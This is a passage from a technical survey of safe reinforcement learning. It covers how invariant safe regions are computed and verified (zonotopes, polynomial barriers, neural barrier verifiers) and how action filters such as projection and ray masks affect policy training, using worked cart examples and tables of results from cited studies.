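This is the same kind of matrix as in Bitsoris's condition. The entries of G depend linearly on the Kᵢ, so one linear program can find T and the Kᵢ together.

On a laptop, the program took less than 12 seconds for a system with 40 states and 20 inputs, where a box has about a trillion corners. A version that checked every corner took more than 160 seconds with 15 states. The restriction to linear formulas had almost no effect on the largest box that passed. On 1,000 random systems with up to 12 states, Fiacchini and Alamir compared the largest box that passed their test with the largest that passed the exact test. The relative difference was mostly between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻¹², which may be only rounding error.

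Measuring how much of the maximal control-invariant set the method covers requires a large system for which that set is known. The test used a 30-state system made by combining 15 independent two-state systems and applying a random change of coordinates to hide their independence. It compared how far the method's region and the maximal set extended in 100 random directions. The region came closer to the maximal set with a horizon of ten steps than with one of five.

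However, the region has no explicit list of faces, so testing whether a state belongs to it requires solving another linear program, which has 1,165 variables for 30 states, 15 inputs and ten steps. Some of the computation therefore moves from the proof to run time, as it does when PS2-RL simulates its backup policy. The method also assumes linear dynamics without disturbances.

### Containment of zonotopes

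A zonotope with 40 generators in 20 dimensions can be stored as 800 numbers plus its centre, but it can have about 550 billion corners. Finding the zonotope reached after one step still takes little computation, but to prove invariance, the engineer must also show that it lies inside the original one.

This containment problem is co-NP-complete. A single point that lies in the first set but not in the second is a short proof that containment fails, but nobody knows a general way to give a short proof that it holds.

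There is a cheap sufficient test. Let both zonotopes be centred at the origin, with generators in the columns of G₁ and G₂. The first lies inside the second if there is a matrix Γ such that

G₁ = G₂Γ, where the absolute values in each row of Γ add up to at most 1.

These conditions prove containment because any point of the first zonotope is G₁λ = G₂(Γλ), where the entries of λ are between −1 and 1, and the row condition keeps the entries of Γλ in the same range. Finding Γ is a linear program with 1,600 unknowns if each zonotope has 40 generators. For the cart's parallelogram, Γ contains the four weights that proved its invariance earlier, and each row adds up to exactly 1. The test can fail even when the first zonotope is inside the second, but it never certifies a false containment.

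### Matrix inequalities for ellipsoids and polynomials

The optimization problem for finding an ellipsoid stays small as the number of states grows. For a discrete-time system with one input, the problem given in the section on ellipsoids has 65 unknowns with 10 states and 230 with 20. Its main matrix inequality grows from 20 × 20 to 40 × 40. A general-purpose solver does work roughly proportional to the cube of the number of unknowns at each iteration, so each iteration takes about 44 times as much work with 20 states as with 10. Once the ellipsoid is found, checking whether a point lies inside it takes a few hundred multiplications.

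Polynomial barriers need much larger matrices. To prove that a polynomial p is a sum of squares, the solver collects monomials up to half the degree of p in a vector z and looks for a positive semidefinite matrix G with p = zᵀGz. For example, x² + 2xv + 2v² equals (x + v)² + v², with z = (x, v) and G = [[1, 1], [1, 2]]. The number of monomials up to degree d in n variables is

(n + d)! / (n! d!).

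With ten states, this gives 66 monomials up to degree 2 and 286 up to degree 3.

Suppose the barrier has degree 4 and the dynamics have degree 3. The rate of change of h then has degree 6, so z contains monomials up to degree 3. With 10 states, G is a 286 × 286 matrix, and the solver has to match 8,008 coefficients of p. With 20 states, G is 1,771 × 1,771 and there are 230,230 coefficients. A standard solver works with a square matrix with one row per coefficient. Stored in full, this matrix takes up half a gigabyte for 10 states and 424 gigabytes for 20, and each iteration takes about 24,000 times as long. Sparse dynamics or symmetries can shrink these numbers a lot, but not every system has them.

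### Grids

Grid methods store a value for each point of a grid over the state space and update the values until they stop changing. The result approximates the maximal control-invariant set, whatever its shape, which makes grids a good reference for small systems. But the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable and 8 bytes per value, a grid over five state variables takes 80 gigabytes, and a grid over six takes 8 terabytes.

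Wang (2023), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, puts the practical limit at five states. An engineer can split some systems into smaller subsystems, compute a region for each, and then combine the regions.

### Why a ReLU barrier describes a union of polyhedra

A neural network can represent a barrier function with far fewer numbers than a grid. Many such networks use ReLU neurons, which output max(0, y), where y is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs plus a constant. Each neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output y.

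If we fix which neurons are on, each layer of a ReLU network is an affine function (linear plus a constant) of the previous one, so the network's output h is an affine function of the state. The states that produce this on-off pattern satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a polyhedron. Within that polyhedron, h ≥ 0 is one more linear inequality. The safe region of a ReLU barrier is therefore a union of polyhedra, one for each pattern that some safe state produces.

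The barrier function of any polytope is also a ReLU network, because the smaller of two numbers a and b is a − max(0, a − b), and repeating this gives the smallest of all the face margins.

Checking a region is difficult because a neural network can divide the state space into so many pieces. One hidden layer of 64 neurons can create up to 2,081 pieces with two states, about 180 billion with ten and 3.4 × 10¹⁶ with twenty.

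### Exact checking

An exact check covers every piece on which the barrier condition could fail. The gradient of h is constant on each piece, so if the dynamics are linear, checking a piece takes one or a few linear programs. The gradient jumps where pieces meet, so the check there has to account for the gradients on both sides.

Solvers do not list the pieces one by one. They can encode each neuron's output z with a variable b that is 0 when the neuron is on and 1 when it is off:

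0 ≤ z − y ≤ Mb and 0 ≤ z ≤ M(1 − b),

where M is a number larger than any value the neuron can take. If b = 0, these inequalities force z = y, and if b = 1, they force z = 0. The result is a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver can often rule out many on-off patterns at once, but in the worst case each additional neuron doubles the work.

Satisfiability solvers, which search for a state that breaks the exact condition, have similar trouble. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that both kinds of solver scale poorly with network size. Wang says the satisfiability approach only works for very simple networks.

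### Branch and bound

A branch-and-bound verifier computes a guaranteed lower bound for the barrier condition over a whole box of states, which is easier than checking the condition exactly. If the bound is not negative, the condition holds throughout the box. Otherwise the verifier splits the box and tries again on the parts.

Suppose the condition reduces to x² − x + 0.3 ≥ 0 for x between 0 and 1. This holds, because the minimum is 0.05, at x = 0.5. Bounding x² and −x separately gives a lower bound of 0 − 1 + 0.3 = −0.7, which is too low to prove the condition. On a shorter interval of width w starting at a, the same method gives a lower bound of a² − a + 0.3 − w. An interval starting at 0 can therefore be up to 0.3 wide, but one starting at 0.5 can be at most 0.05 wide, so the verifier makes the most splits where the margin is smallest.

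Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. The line x − 0.25 touches the curve x² from below at x = 0.5, so x² − x + 0.3 is at least (x − 0.25) − x + 0.3 = 0.05. This proves the condition on the whole interval without splitting it.

Vertovec and colleagues use linear bounds of this kind for neural barriers. Over a small region, they place each neuron's curved activation between two lines and carry the bounds through the network layer by layer. In continuous time, they also need bounds on the gradient of h, which is a product of matrices, one per layer. They bound products with inequalities that are linear in the factors. For example, if a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 2, then (a − 1)(b − 2) ≥ 0, so ab ≥ 2a + b − 2.

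Their method works for many activation functions, whereas earlier branch-and-bound verifiers for neural barriers handled only ReLU networks. It divides the state space into simplices, processes many in parallel on a graphics processor, and splits those whose bounds are too loose. In their experiments, it verified larger networks than the satisfiability solvers could.

Systems with many states remain hard to check. Halving a box along every axis produces 4 smaller boxes when there are two states, 1,024 when there are ten, and about a million when there are twenty. A verifier can choose to split only the axes that matter most, but how much work this avoids depends on the system.

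### Verification during training

When a proof fails, the engineer can see where the network needs more training. Wang's method alternates between a learner and a branch-and-bound verifier. The verifier looks for parts of the state space where it cannot guarantee the barrier condition, and the learner adds states from those parts to its training data, until the verifier finds no more. Wang tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a two-dimensional navigation task. On the nonlinear test system, it certified a larger safe region than earlier neural barriers.

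The verifier's bound can also be part of the training objective. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verification tool, calls this certified training. The learner adjusts the weights to push the guaranteed lower bound above zero. This favours networks that have tight bounds and are therefore much easier to verify. If the bound stays negative on part of the state space, the learner splits that part during training.

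*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trains a network with a loss that covers whole sets of states instead of samples, so a loss of zero proves that the network is a valid certificate. Training can fail to reach zero, and the outcome depends on the random initial weights, so the paper repeats each experiment with ten random seeds and measures the share of runs that end with a valid certificate.

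### Samples with a limit on the slope

Another way to cover a continuous set of states is to check samples and bound how much the barrier condition can change between them. If the condition holds with margin δ at a sample and changes by at most L (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance, it holds for every state within δ/L of that sample.

The samples must then cover the region densely enough. To have a sample within 0.1 of every point in the box from −1 to 1 in each direction, a regular grid needs 225 samples with two states, about 10¹⁵ with ten and 10³³ with twenty.

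Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, combine this idea with the piecewise affine form of ReLU networks. They divide the state space into simplices with sampled states at the corners. The unknowns are the values of h at these corners, and h is affine in between. At each corner of a simplex, the sampled next state has to satisfy

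h(next state) > γh(s) + bLc,

where γ is a non-negative number chosen for that simplex, b limits the slope of h, L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics and c is the simplex's diameter. The term bLc covers everything that could go wrong between the corners. The method therefore needs no model, only samples and a valid L.

This term also excludes some safe regions. Because h is zero on the boundary, the next state from there must be strictly inside the region. From the curved edge of the cart's leaf, even full braking only moves the cart along the edge, so this method can't certify the whole leaf.

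Strong and colleagues tested it on three systems with two states each:

| System | Sampled transitions | Iterations to a valid barrier | Further iterations to enlarge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no input | 441 | 34 | 9,966 |
| Nonlinear, no input | 10,201 | 12 | 66 |
| Linear, with input | 9,261 | 10 | 13 |

An iteration typically took 1 to 110 seconds, so the first test needed almost three hours even at one second each. For the linear system with an input, the region's area was close to that of the maximal control-invariant set.

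Dividing the state space into simplices itself limits how many states a method can handle. The standard way of dividing an n-dimensional cube produces n! simplices, which is 2 for two states and 3.6 million for ten. Strong and colleagues write that common triangulations become difficult beyond six dimensions, although recent methods reach 17.

### Fewer samples away from the boundary

*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) reduces the number of samples by spacing them further apart deep inside the region, where the barrier function h is large. There, h can drop a lot in one step and the state will still be safe, so a larger error does no harm.

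They divide the region into bands according to the value of h. At the samples, they check the condition h(next state) ≥ (1 − η)h + δ, and they want to conclude that h(next state) ≥ (1 − η′)h holds everywhere, where η′ is larger than η. The distance from any state in a band to the nearest sample can then be as large as

(δ + (η′ − η)h) / (L_h(L_f + 1 − η′)),

where h is the lowest value in the band, and L_h and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the barrier and of the system under its controller. In their example with η = 0.2 and η′ = 0.4, this distance is about 0.003 near the boundary and 0.04 in the innermost band.

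The example is a two-state nonlinear oscillator that must stay in a ring. The table compares the number of samples at uniform density with the number in bands.

| η′ | Samples, uniform density | Samples, in bands | Bands | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2,788,210 | 273,676 | 32 | 15.1 s |
| 0.6 | 2,294,426 | 139,697 | 20 | 9.7 s |
| 0.8 | 2,064,837 | 111,581 | 11 | 5.7 s |

The bands cut the number of samples by 90% or more, but Mulagaleti and Del Prete point out that their bound on this number still grows exponentially with the number of states. The proof also has a gap, because they estimate L_f from the largest ratio they find among pairs of sampled states, and this estimate can be too low but not too high. If it is too low, the samples are too far apart for the guarantee to hold.

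### Checking a trained policy with template polyhedra

For a policy that is already trained, the question is instead whether its own actions keep the machine safe. *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) presents the first method for checking this for neural policies over unlimited time. The method uses template polyhedra, whose face directions the engineer chooses in advance.

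The verifier starts with the possible initial states and computes polyhedra that contain every state the machine could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. For each face direction, it solves a mixed-integer program with an on-off variable for every neuron to find how far the next states can extend. If the polyhedra for some step lie inside those already found and no polyhedron contains an unsafe state, the machine stays safe forever. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the polyhedra also contain states the machine cannot reach.

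Whether this works can depend on the choice of directions. In one test, a car follows another that drives at constant speed. Boxes were so coarse that they included collisions. Octagons ruled out collisions, but they also tracked the cars' positions on the road, which keep increasing, so the verifier never stopped finding new states. With a custom template that tracked the gap between the cars and ignored their absolute positions, the verifier proved that the cars don't collide.

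The policies had two hidden layers of 64 neurons (32 for the bouncing ball) and chose between two actions, so they were simpler than policies for continuous control. Bacci and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per policy.

| Task | State variables | Template | Policies proved safe | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Boxes | 11 of 11 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | 2 | Octagons | 11 of 11 | 47 s |
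| Cart-pole, time step 0.001 | 4 | Custom | 4 of 6 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, time step 0.02 | 4 | Custom | 3 of 6 | 174 s |
| Car following | 6 | Custom | 20 of 22 | 171 s |
| Car following, noisy sensors | 6 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 124 s |

The times are averages over successful proofs only. A policy without a proof may be unsafe, or the verifier may have run out of time. The table also makes the method look more scalable than it is, because the custom templates ignore some variables. The cart-pole template, for example, includes only the pole's angle and angular velocity.

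### Proofs for a limited number of steps

Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, consider invariance too hard to prove for all but the simplest dynamics. They prove only that the machine stays safe for its first K steps, for example 50 steps as a drone passes a group of obstacles. They represent both the policy and the machine's dynamics by neural networks, so a standard network verifier can bound the states after each step.

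Training starts with a small number of steps, K, and increases it gradually. The learner stores initial states that led to violations or near-violations at any stage, because a proof for K steps must also cover all earlier steps. If no single policy works for all initial states, the learner keeps the current policy for the states where the proof succeeds and trains another for the rest. After a small change to the weights, the verifier reuses results from its previous run.

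They tested this on lane following, avoiding obstacles with a car, and three drone tasks, one of them with moving obstacles. The verified horizons were up to ten times as long as those of the best earlier methods. The policies also had no violations in complete test episodes, which ran well beyond K, but the evidence for the steps after K is only empirical.

### Training a policy for a given polytope

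Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, keep the unlimited guarantee and reduce the computation by checking faces instead of corners. The engineer fixes a polytope, and training adjusts a neural controller until the polytope is invariant. For each face, a network verifier and interval arithmetic bound how fast the state can move outwards anywhere on it. By Nagumo's theorem, the polytope is invariant if none of these bounds is positive. The bounds are differentiable, so the training loss can penalise the positive ones.

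The introductory example is the cart without its acceleration limit. The polytope |x| ≤ 1, |v| ≤ 1 and |x + v| ≤ 1 is the six-faced region found earlier, which covers 56% of the leaf, and the controller is u = −2x − 3v. On the face x = 1, interval arithmetic alone would allow any velocity up to 1, so it could not rule out the cart moving outwards. But the condition x + v ≤ 1 implies v ≤ 0 there, and the method uses such relations to tighten its bounds. On the face x + v = 1, the sum x + v falls at rate 2, but the method can guarantee only a rate of 4/3. That is enough here, but on a harder problem such a loose bound could prevent a proof.

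They compared the method with an earlier one, FI-ODE, on a segway model with three states and 11 physical parameters, each of which could be wrong by up to 2%.

| Method | Total time | Volume of certified region |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant polytope | 150 s | 0.00152 |
| FI-ODE | 2,758 s | 0.158 |

Compiling the program took 139 of the 150 seconds, and training took the other 11. The new method was 18 times as fast, but its region was about 100 times smaller. Harapanahalli and Coogan suspect the region is smaller because their method uses a fixed polytope, while FI-ODE can shape its region during training.

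The test on larger systems used a shared controller trained for a line of vehicles, each with two states, position and velocity. Disturbances could change each vehicle's acceleration by up to 10%.

| Vehicles | States | Setup | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

With 28 vehicles, the polytope has 168 faces but about 6 × 10²¹ corners, so checking every corner would be infeasible. When the number of states grew sevenfold, the total time grew 36-fold, which is much less than exponential growth would produce.

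However, the vehicles are an easy case for a system with so many states. Each one moves like the cart and affects the others only through the controller, so the polytope can be a simple product of six-faced regions. The controller also only had to keep the vehicles inside the polytope. A humanoid robot with 56 states, whose joints all act on each other, would be a much harder test.

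## How the description affects what the policy learns

A safe region determines which actions are safe in a given state. When the policy proposes an unsafe action, a filter needs a rule for choosing a safe one to replace it. Every rule that always picks from the set of safe actions gives the same safety guarantee, but the choice of rule affects what the policy can learn, and some rules work only with a particular description of the set.

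### Four ways to make an action safe

Suppose the cart can also accelerate sideways, where it has plenty of room. An action is then a point (u₁, u₂) in a square, with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and u₁ is the acceleration towards the wall. At x = 0.4 and v = 1, with steps of 0.1, staying safe requires u₁ ≤ 0. The safe action set is therefore the left half of the square, a rectangle with centre (−0.5, 0). The policy proposes (0.7, 0.6).

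Projection applies the nearest safe action, here (0, 0.6), and leaves safe proposals alone. Barrier filters and PS2-RL's last layer work this way.

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Control-Affine Systems with Vertex Networks*, instead use a weighted average of the safe set's corners. The network outputs non-negative weights that add up to 1, one for each corner, and the machine applies the resulting average as its action. Weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1 give the action (−0.2, 0.2). Every such average is safe because the set is convex. The averaging takes almost no time, but the corners can move whenever the state changes, and there can be very many of them.

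Tabas and Zhang (2021) argue in *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* that vertex mixing is possible only for regions with very simple geometry, so they use the faces instead. Their network outputs a virtual action v in a square. The gauge map moves v into the safe action set, keeping its relative distance to the edge and its direction, which is now measured from an interior point of the set. For example, the virtual action (0.7, 0.6) is 70% of the way from the middle of the square to its edge. If the interior point is (−0.5, 0), the gauge map moves this action to (−0.15, 0.3), which is 70% of the way from the interior point to the edge of the rectangle.

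In general, shift the safe set so that the interior point is at the origin, and write its faces as fᵢ·w ≤ gᵢ. The map multiplies v by

(largest |vⱼ|) / (largest fᵢ·v/gᵢ).

The interior point is the action of a linear controller that keeps the state in the region, so a network output of zero reproduces that controller.

*Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced the ray mask, which does something similar with the proposed action itself. The proposal (0.7, 0.6) is 80% of the way from the centre of the safe set to the edge of the full square. The mask moves it to (−0.1, 0.2), which is 80% of the way from the centre to the edge of the safe set. It also moves actions that were already safe. For example, (−0.2, 0) becomes (−0.4, 0), which brakes twice as hard.

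| Rule | What it needs | Work per step | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Any convex set | Usually one quadratic program; a formula for a single face | Lost perpendicular to the face |
| Vertex mixing | The corners | Updating the corners, then a weighted sum | Survives in every direction |
| Gauge map | The faces and an interior point | One short formula per face | Survives, but shrinks where the set is narrow |
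| Ray mask | A centre and the distance to the edge | One linear program for a zonotope, plus finding the centre if it is unknown | Survives, but shrinks along the ray |

### How projection erases part of the gradient

Many learning algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the action raises the expected reward fastest. If the filter is part of the policy, this gradient has to pass back through it. For a flat face a·u = b, projection is the barrier filter's formula, u = w + (b − a·w)a/|a|² for an unsafe proposal w. The derivative of u with respect to w is the matrix

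J = I − aaᵀ/|a|².

Multiplying it by a gives Ja = a − a = 0, so moving the proposal perpendicular to the face has no effect on the applied action. If g is the gradient at the applied action, the policy receives

Jg = g − (a·g)a/|a|²,

which is g without its perpendicular part.

Suppose the best action in the example is (−0.5, 0.2), and the reward is minus the squared distance from it. At the applied action (0, 0.6) the gradient is (−1, −0.8), but the policy receives only (0, −0.8). Its proposal moves from (0.7, 0.6) to (0.7, 0.2) and stays there, while the machine keeps applying (0, 0.2). The ray mask keeps both components of the gradient, so the policy can reach the best action.

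If the best action is (0.5, 0.2), on the unsafe side, projection does no harm. The erased component would only have pushed the cart towards the wall, and (0, 0.2) is the best safe action. Projection is therefore most harmful when the best action is well inside the safe set.

The shape of the set also affects the gradient. If a second wall required u₂ ≤ 0, every proposal in the upper right quarter of the square would become (0, 0), and the policy would receive no gradient from them. An ellipsoid has no corners, so projection onto it removes only one component of the gradient, although it shrinks the others. The main experiments on these rules use polytopes and zonotopes, so they don't test whether ellipsoids are easier to learn with.

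### What the mapping does to training

Zheng and colleagues reported that vertex mixing outperformed projection in their numerical examples.

Tabas and Zhang tested the gauge map on a simulated power grid with three generators, three loads and three controllable sources, such as batteries. The policy had to keep the generators' angles within 0.1 radians of their normal values for any loads within known limits. After 200 training episodes of 100 steps, the policy had lower costs than the linear controller that came with the region. But that controller was easy to beat because they had chosen it to make the region large, not to keep costs low. A network trained with a penalty instead of the gauge map broke the limit early in training, learned to stay within it, and then broke it again in a test. The experiment shows that a policy can learn well inside a polytope, but not that the gauge map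 is the best way to do it, because it included neither projection nor vertex mixing.

Stolz and colleagues compared several mappings on four simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that learns from sampled rewards. Besides the ray mask, they tested a generator mask, a method for zonotopes related to vertex mixing. The policy chooses a coefficient between −1 and 1 for each generator, and one matrix multiplication turns these into an action. They also tested a simpler method that replaces each forbidden action with a random allowed one. The table shows the average returns (higher is better).

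| Task | Share of actions allowed | No mask | Random replacement | Ray mask | Generator mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding an obstacle | 70% | −71.0 | −60.2 | −20.5 | 18.6 |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 28% | −0.80 | −0.25 | −0.26 | −0.25 |
| Quadrotor in 3D | 25% | −1.00 | −0.68 | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Two-legged walker | about 8% | 1 | 235 | 1,942 | 1,444 |

On the quadrotors, the masks did about as well as random replacement, so keeping the actions inside the set helped, but the method made little difference. On the other two tasks, the mapping made a big difference. Stolz and colleagues suggest that masks beat replacement when the allowed set is not too small, but the walker, where the allowed set is the smallest share of the action space, doesn't fit this pattern. The walker's set also represents a limit on motor power, not safety, and episodes ended whenever the unmasked policy exceeded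 it. Without that limit, ordinary PPO did slightly better than the ray mask.

On the walker, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a mask, 2.7 times with the ray mask and 2.5 times with random replacement. Training with a third mask, which samples directly from the part of the policy's distribution inside the set, took about 170 times as long.

Walter and colleagues directly compared projection with the ray mask, using zonotopes for both. Their main learner, short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), computes gradients through a differentiable simulator, so it needs the derivative of the filter. They also tested PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which treat the filter as part of the environment. The table gives average returns over ten seeds, excluding runs that failed to converge.

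| Task | Learner | No filter | Projection | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | SHAC | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| | SAC | −14 | −1,083 | −424 |
| | PPO | −596 | −10 | −12 |
| Quadrotor | SHAC | −157 | −333 | −251 |
| | SAC | −1,046 | −338 | −377 |
| | PPO | −1,710 | −402 | −379 |
| Household energy | SHAC | −114,164 | −89,167 | −8,793 |
| | SAC | −5,225 | −150,179 | −1,843 |
| | PPO | −2,739 | −2,293 | −339,006 |

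Neither mapping is better in every case. For SHAC on the quadrotor, both mappings reduce performance, and projection seems to reduce it more, though the confidence intervals overlap. The gradient calculation predicts this, because the best action in a balancing task is usually safe. On the energy task, the ray mask performed much better than projection for SHAC and SAC but very badly for PPO. Walter and colleagues attribute the PPO result to the smaller learning steps along the ray.

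Adding the squared distance between the proposed and applied actions to the training loss made projection perform about as well as training without a filter. This term pulls the proposal back towards the safe set along exactly the direction that projection erases.

They also tried a curved version of the ray mask that changes safe actions less. In the example, it moves (−0.2, 0) to (−0.23, 0), while the ordinary mask moves it to (−0.4, 0). But at the unsafe proposal (0.7, 0), the curved mask keeps only 3% of the gradient along the ray, compared with 33% for the ordinary mask. On its own, the curved mask produced worse policies than projection in the balancing tasks, which surprised them. Combined with the distance term, it gave the best result on the quadrotor.

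Another test changed only how the ray mask finds the centre of the set. One method moves both safe and unsafe actions smoothly, while the other leaves safe actions unchanged. SHAC earned higher returns with the smooth method, at −251 versus −432 on the quadrotor and −8,793 versus −79,594 on the energy task. Walter and colleagues conclude that a smooth mapping seems to matter more for learning than rare interventions.

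### In the policy or in the environment

An engineer can treat projection as part of the environment, so that the learner observes only its effects, or make it the last layer of the policy and differentiate through it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) prove that the best achievable reward is the same either way. The training updates are also identical for algorithms such as A2C, which sample actions from a probability distribution and learn values for states but not for actions.

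The filter's placement matters for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy outputs a single action and is trained with the gradient of a critic, a network that estimates the value of each action. If the filter is in the environment, all proposals that project to the same safe action earn the same reward. A perfect critic would give them the same value, so the perpendicular part of the gradient would vanish here too. A real critic usually gives them slightly different values, so some of the perpendicular part remains. If the filter is in the policy, the matrix J always removes it.

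There are remedies for both placements. The engineer can subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the squared size of the correction if the correction is in the environment, or add the distance term that Walter and colleagues used if it is in the policy. Markgraf and colleagues propose a third remedy, a second critic that predicts all future penalties. The distance term can only pull a proposal to the edge of the safe set, whereas this critic can pull it further inside if that avoids later corrections.

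They trained each version seven times on four tasks and tested every policy on ten seeds. The table gives the average returns with TD3, using the best of four penalty weights for each remedy.

| Task | Environment | Environment, penalty | Policy | Policy, distance term | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
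| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Household energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, environment placement did better than policy placement on every task except the pendulum. Adding a remedy made policy placement as good or better. In the navigation task, the simple distance term did best. An obstacle always blocks the direct route in that task, so the best safe action is usually on the edge of the safe set. These results favour all the remedies because each used the best of four weights, and returns varied a lot between runs.

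Setting the penalty weight too high can also lower the return. On the pendulum, the largest penalty in the environment lowered it from −11.5 to −45.5. On the energy task, the two largest penalties stopped all interventions but lowered the return, since the policy stayed away from the boundary even where approaching it would have raised the return. The distance term was less sensitive to its weight. For A2C on the pendulum, it raised the return from −177 to about −8 or better at all four weights.

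Differentiating through the filter took 3.6 to 12.5 times as much computing time as leaving it in the environment. With a single linear constraint, the closed formula avoids most of this cost. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, use such a formula for a simulated four-legged robot. Five networks estimate whether the robot will stay on its feet for the next H steps, and the filter pushes the action in the direction that improves a cautious combination of their estimates. With σ as a measure of how much the networks disagree, the filter applies

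u = w + max(0, b − a·w) a / (|a|² + σ²/ρ).

The term σ²/ρ lets the action fall short of the constraint when the networks disagree. It also stops projection from removing the perpendicular gradient completely, but only 0.001% of that gradient remains when |a| = 1, σ = 0.1, ρ = 1,000 (the paper's setting), and a and b are held fixed. The proposals stay close to the filtered actions because of an "anticipation loss", which is again a squared distance between the two.

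The robot completed more episodes under frequent pushes and motor noise than it did with PPO alone or with PPO and a neural barrier. The critic also differed, so the mapping may not explain the improvement. The region is not certified, and the networks classified 8% of the unsafe episodes on flat ground and 18% on uneven ground as safe.

### What the region itself does to training

A small safe region can slow learning whichever mapping the filter uses. At x = 0 and v = 0.7, the cart's true region allows every acceleration between −1 and 1, but the four-sided polygon allows only u ≤ −0.41. If an untrained policy tries all accelerations equally often, a filter built on the polygon changes about 70% of its proposals. Projection turns them all into −0.41, so they earn the same reward and the policy can't learn which was better. The ray mask preserves a gradient for these proposals, but reduces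 it to 17% of its unfiltered size.

Measuring this effect requires changing the region while keeping the mapping fixed, and few experiments do this. PS2-RL comes close. It kept the same projection layer but replaced a hand-designed backup policy with a learned one, which enlarged the region and roughly halved the tracking errors. Part of that gain comes from the larger region permitting closer tracking, rather than from a change in what the policy learns.

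Stolz and colleagues found that whether a mask works can depend on the shape of the set. For a quadrotor moving in a plane, the sum of the two thrusts lifts the machine and their difference turns it, so the safe actions may form a diagonal band. If the band is |u₁ − u₂| ≤ 0.2, the largest axis-aligned box inside it measures 0.2 by 0.2 and covers 5% of the band, whereas a zonotope with three generators describes the band exactly. When Stolz and colleagues restricted the safe action set to boxes, the optimization problem that computes it often had no solution.

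Stolz and colleagues also varied the number of generators on the walker. The ray mask beat the generator mask with 36 generators, but the generator mask did better in early experiments with 12. Using fewer generators makes the set smaller, but it also means the policy has fewer numbers to choose under the generator mask, and they think this second effect explains the reversal. If so, a more accurate description of the set can make learning harder.

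Ju and colleagues kept their projection and changed the critic that defines the region. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which lowered the returns and sometimes the success rate. They also tried a critic trained in the style of SafeFall, an earlier fall predictor for humanoid robots. On flat ground, it detected falls 12 steps ahead on average, compared with 30 for their own critic. The two critics did about equally well under motor noise, but the earlier warning helped when something pushed the robot. These comparisons isolate the region's effect most clearly, although none of the regions has been proven safe.

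Walter and colleagues describe the choice of set as a trade-off between fitting the true safe set tightly and keeping the containment test fast. Zonotopes make the test fast, but their symmetry can exclude safe actions near the limits of the action space. Markgraf and colleagues found that moving the projection into the policy slowed computation more when the test was harder. Computing time rose by a factor of 3.6 in the navigation task, where the filter only checks whether one action lies in a zonotope. The factor was about 12 for the quadrotor and the energy system, where the filter has to check that a whole zonotope of possible next states lies in the safe region.

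Walter and colleagues add that the number of training samples a filter saves depends strongly on the quality of the safe set, while the extra computing time depends only on the set's representation and dimension. In their pendulum tests, training took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long with projection and 7.5 to 9.9 times as long with the ray mask. If the only goal is faster training, a filter is therefore worth using only when the set is informative or the simulation is slow.

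## Whether the certificate holds under model error, disturbance and sampling

Every certificate is a proof about a model, but a real machine is also affected by friction, wind, worn brakes and payloads that the model leaves out. Engineers usually combine these effects into one term w, so that the next state is f(s, u) + w. Schoellig and colleagues do this for model error and outside disturbances and, for robust guarantees, assume that w stays within a known bounded set.

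A region is robustly control-invariant if every state in it has an admissible input that keeps the next state inside for every w in the assumed set, where w represents model error and disturbance. The controller has to choose the input before it knows w. The usual induction still proves safety, provided the bound on w is correct. The bound is hard to verify for model error, which depends on what the machine is doing and may be largest at untested speeds.

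### A cart with a push of up to 0.2

Suppose an unknown push changes the cart's acceleration by up to 0.2 in either direction. The velocity then changes at rate u + w with |w| ≤ 0.2, and in the worst case full braking slows the cart at a rate of only 0.8. The stopping distance grows from v²/2 to v²/1.6. For a cart moving right, the true safe region becomes

x + v²/1.6 ≤ 1,

with the mirror image for a cart moving left. The top speed falls from 2 to 1.79 and the area from 5.33 to 4.77. Both shrink by a factor of √0.8, a loss of about 11%.

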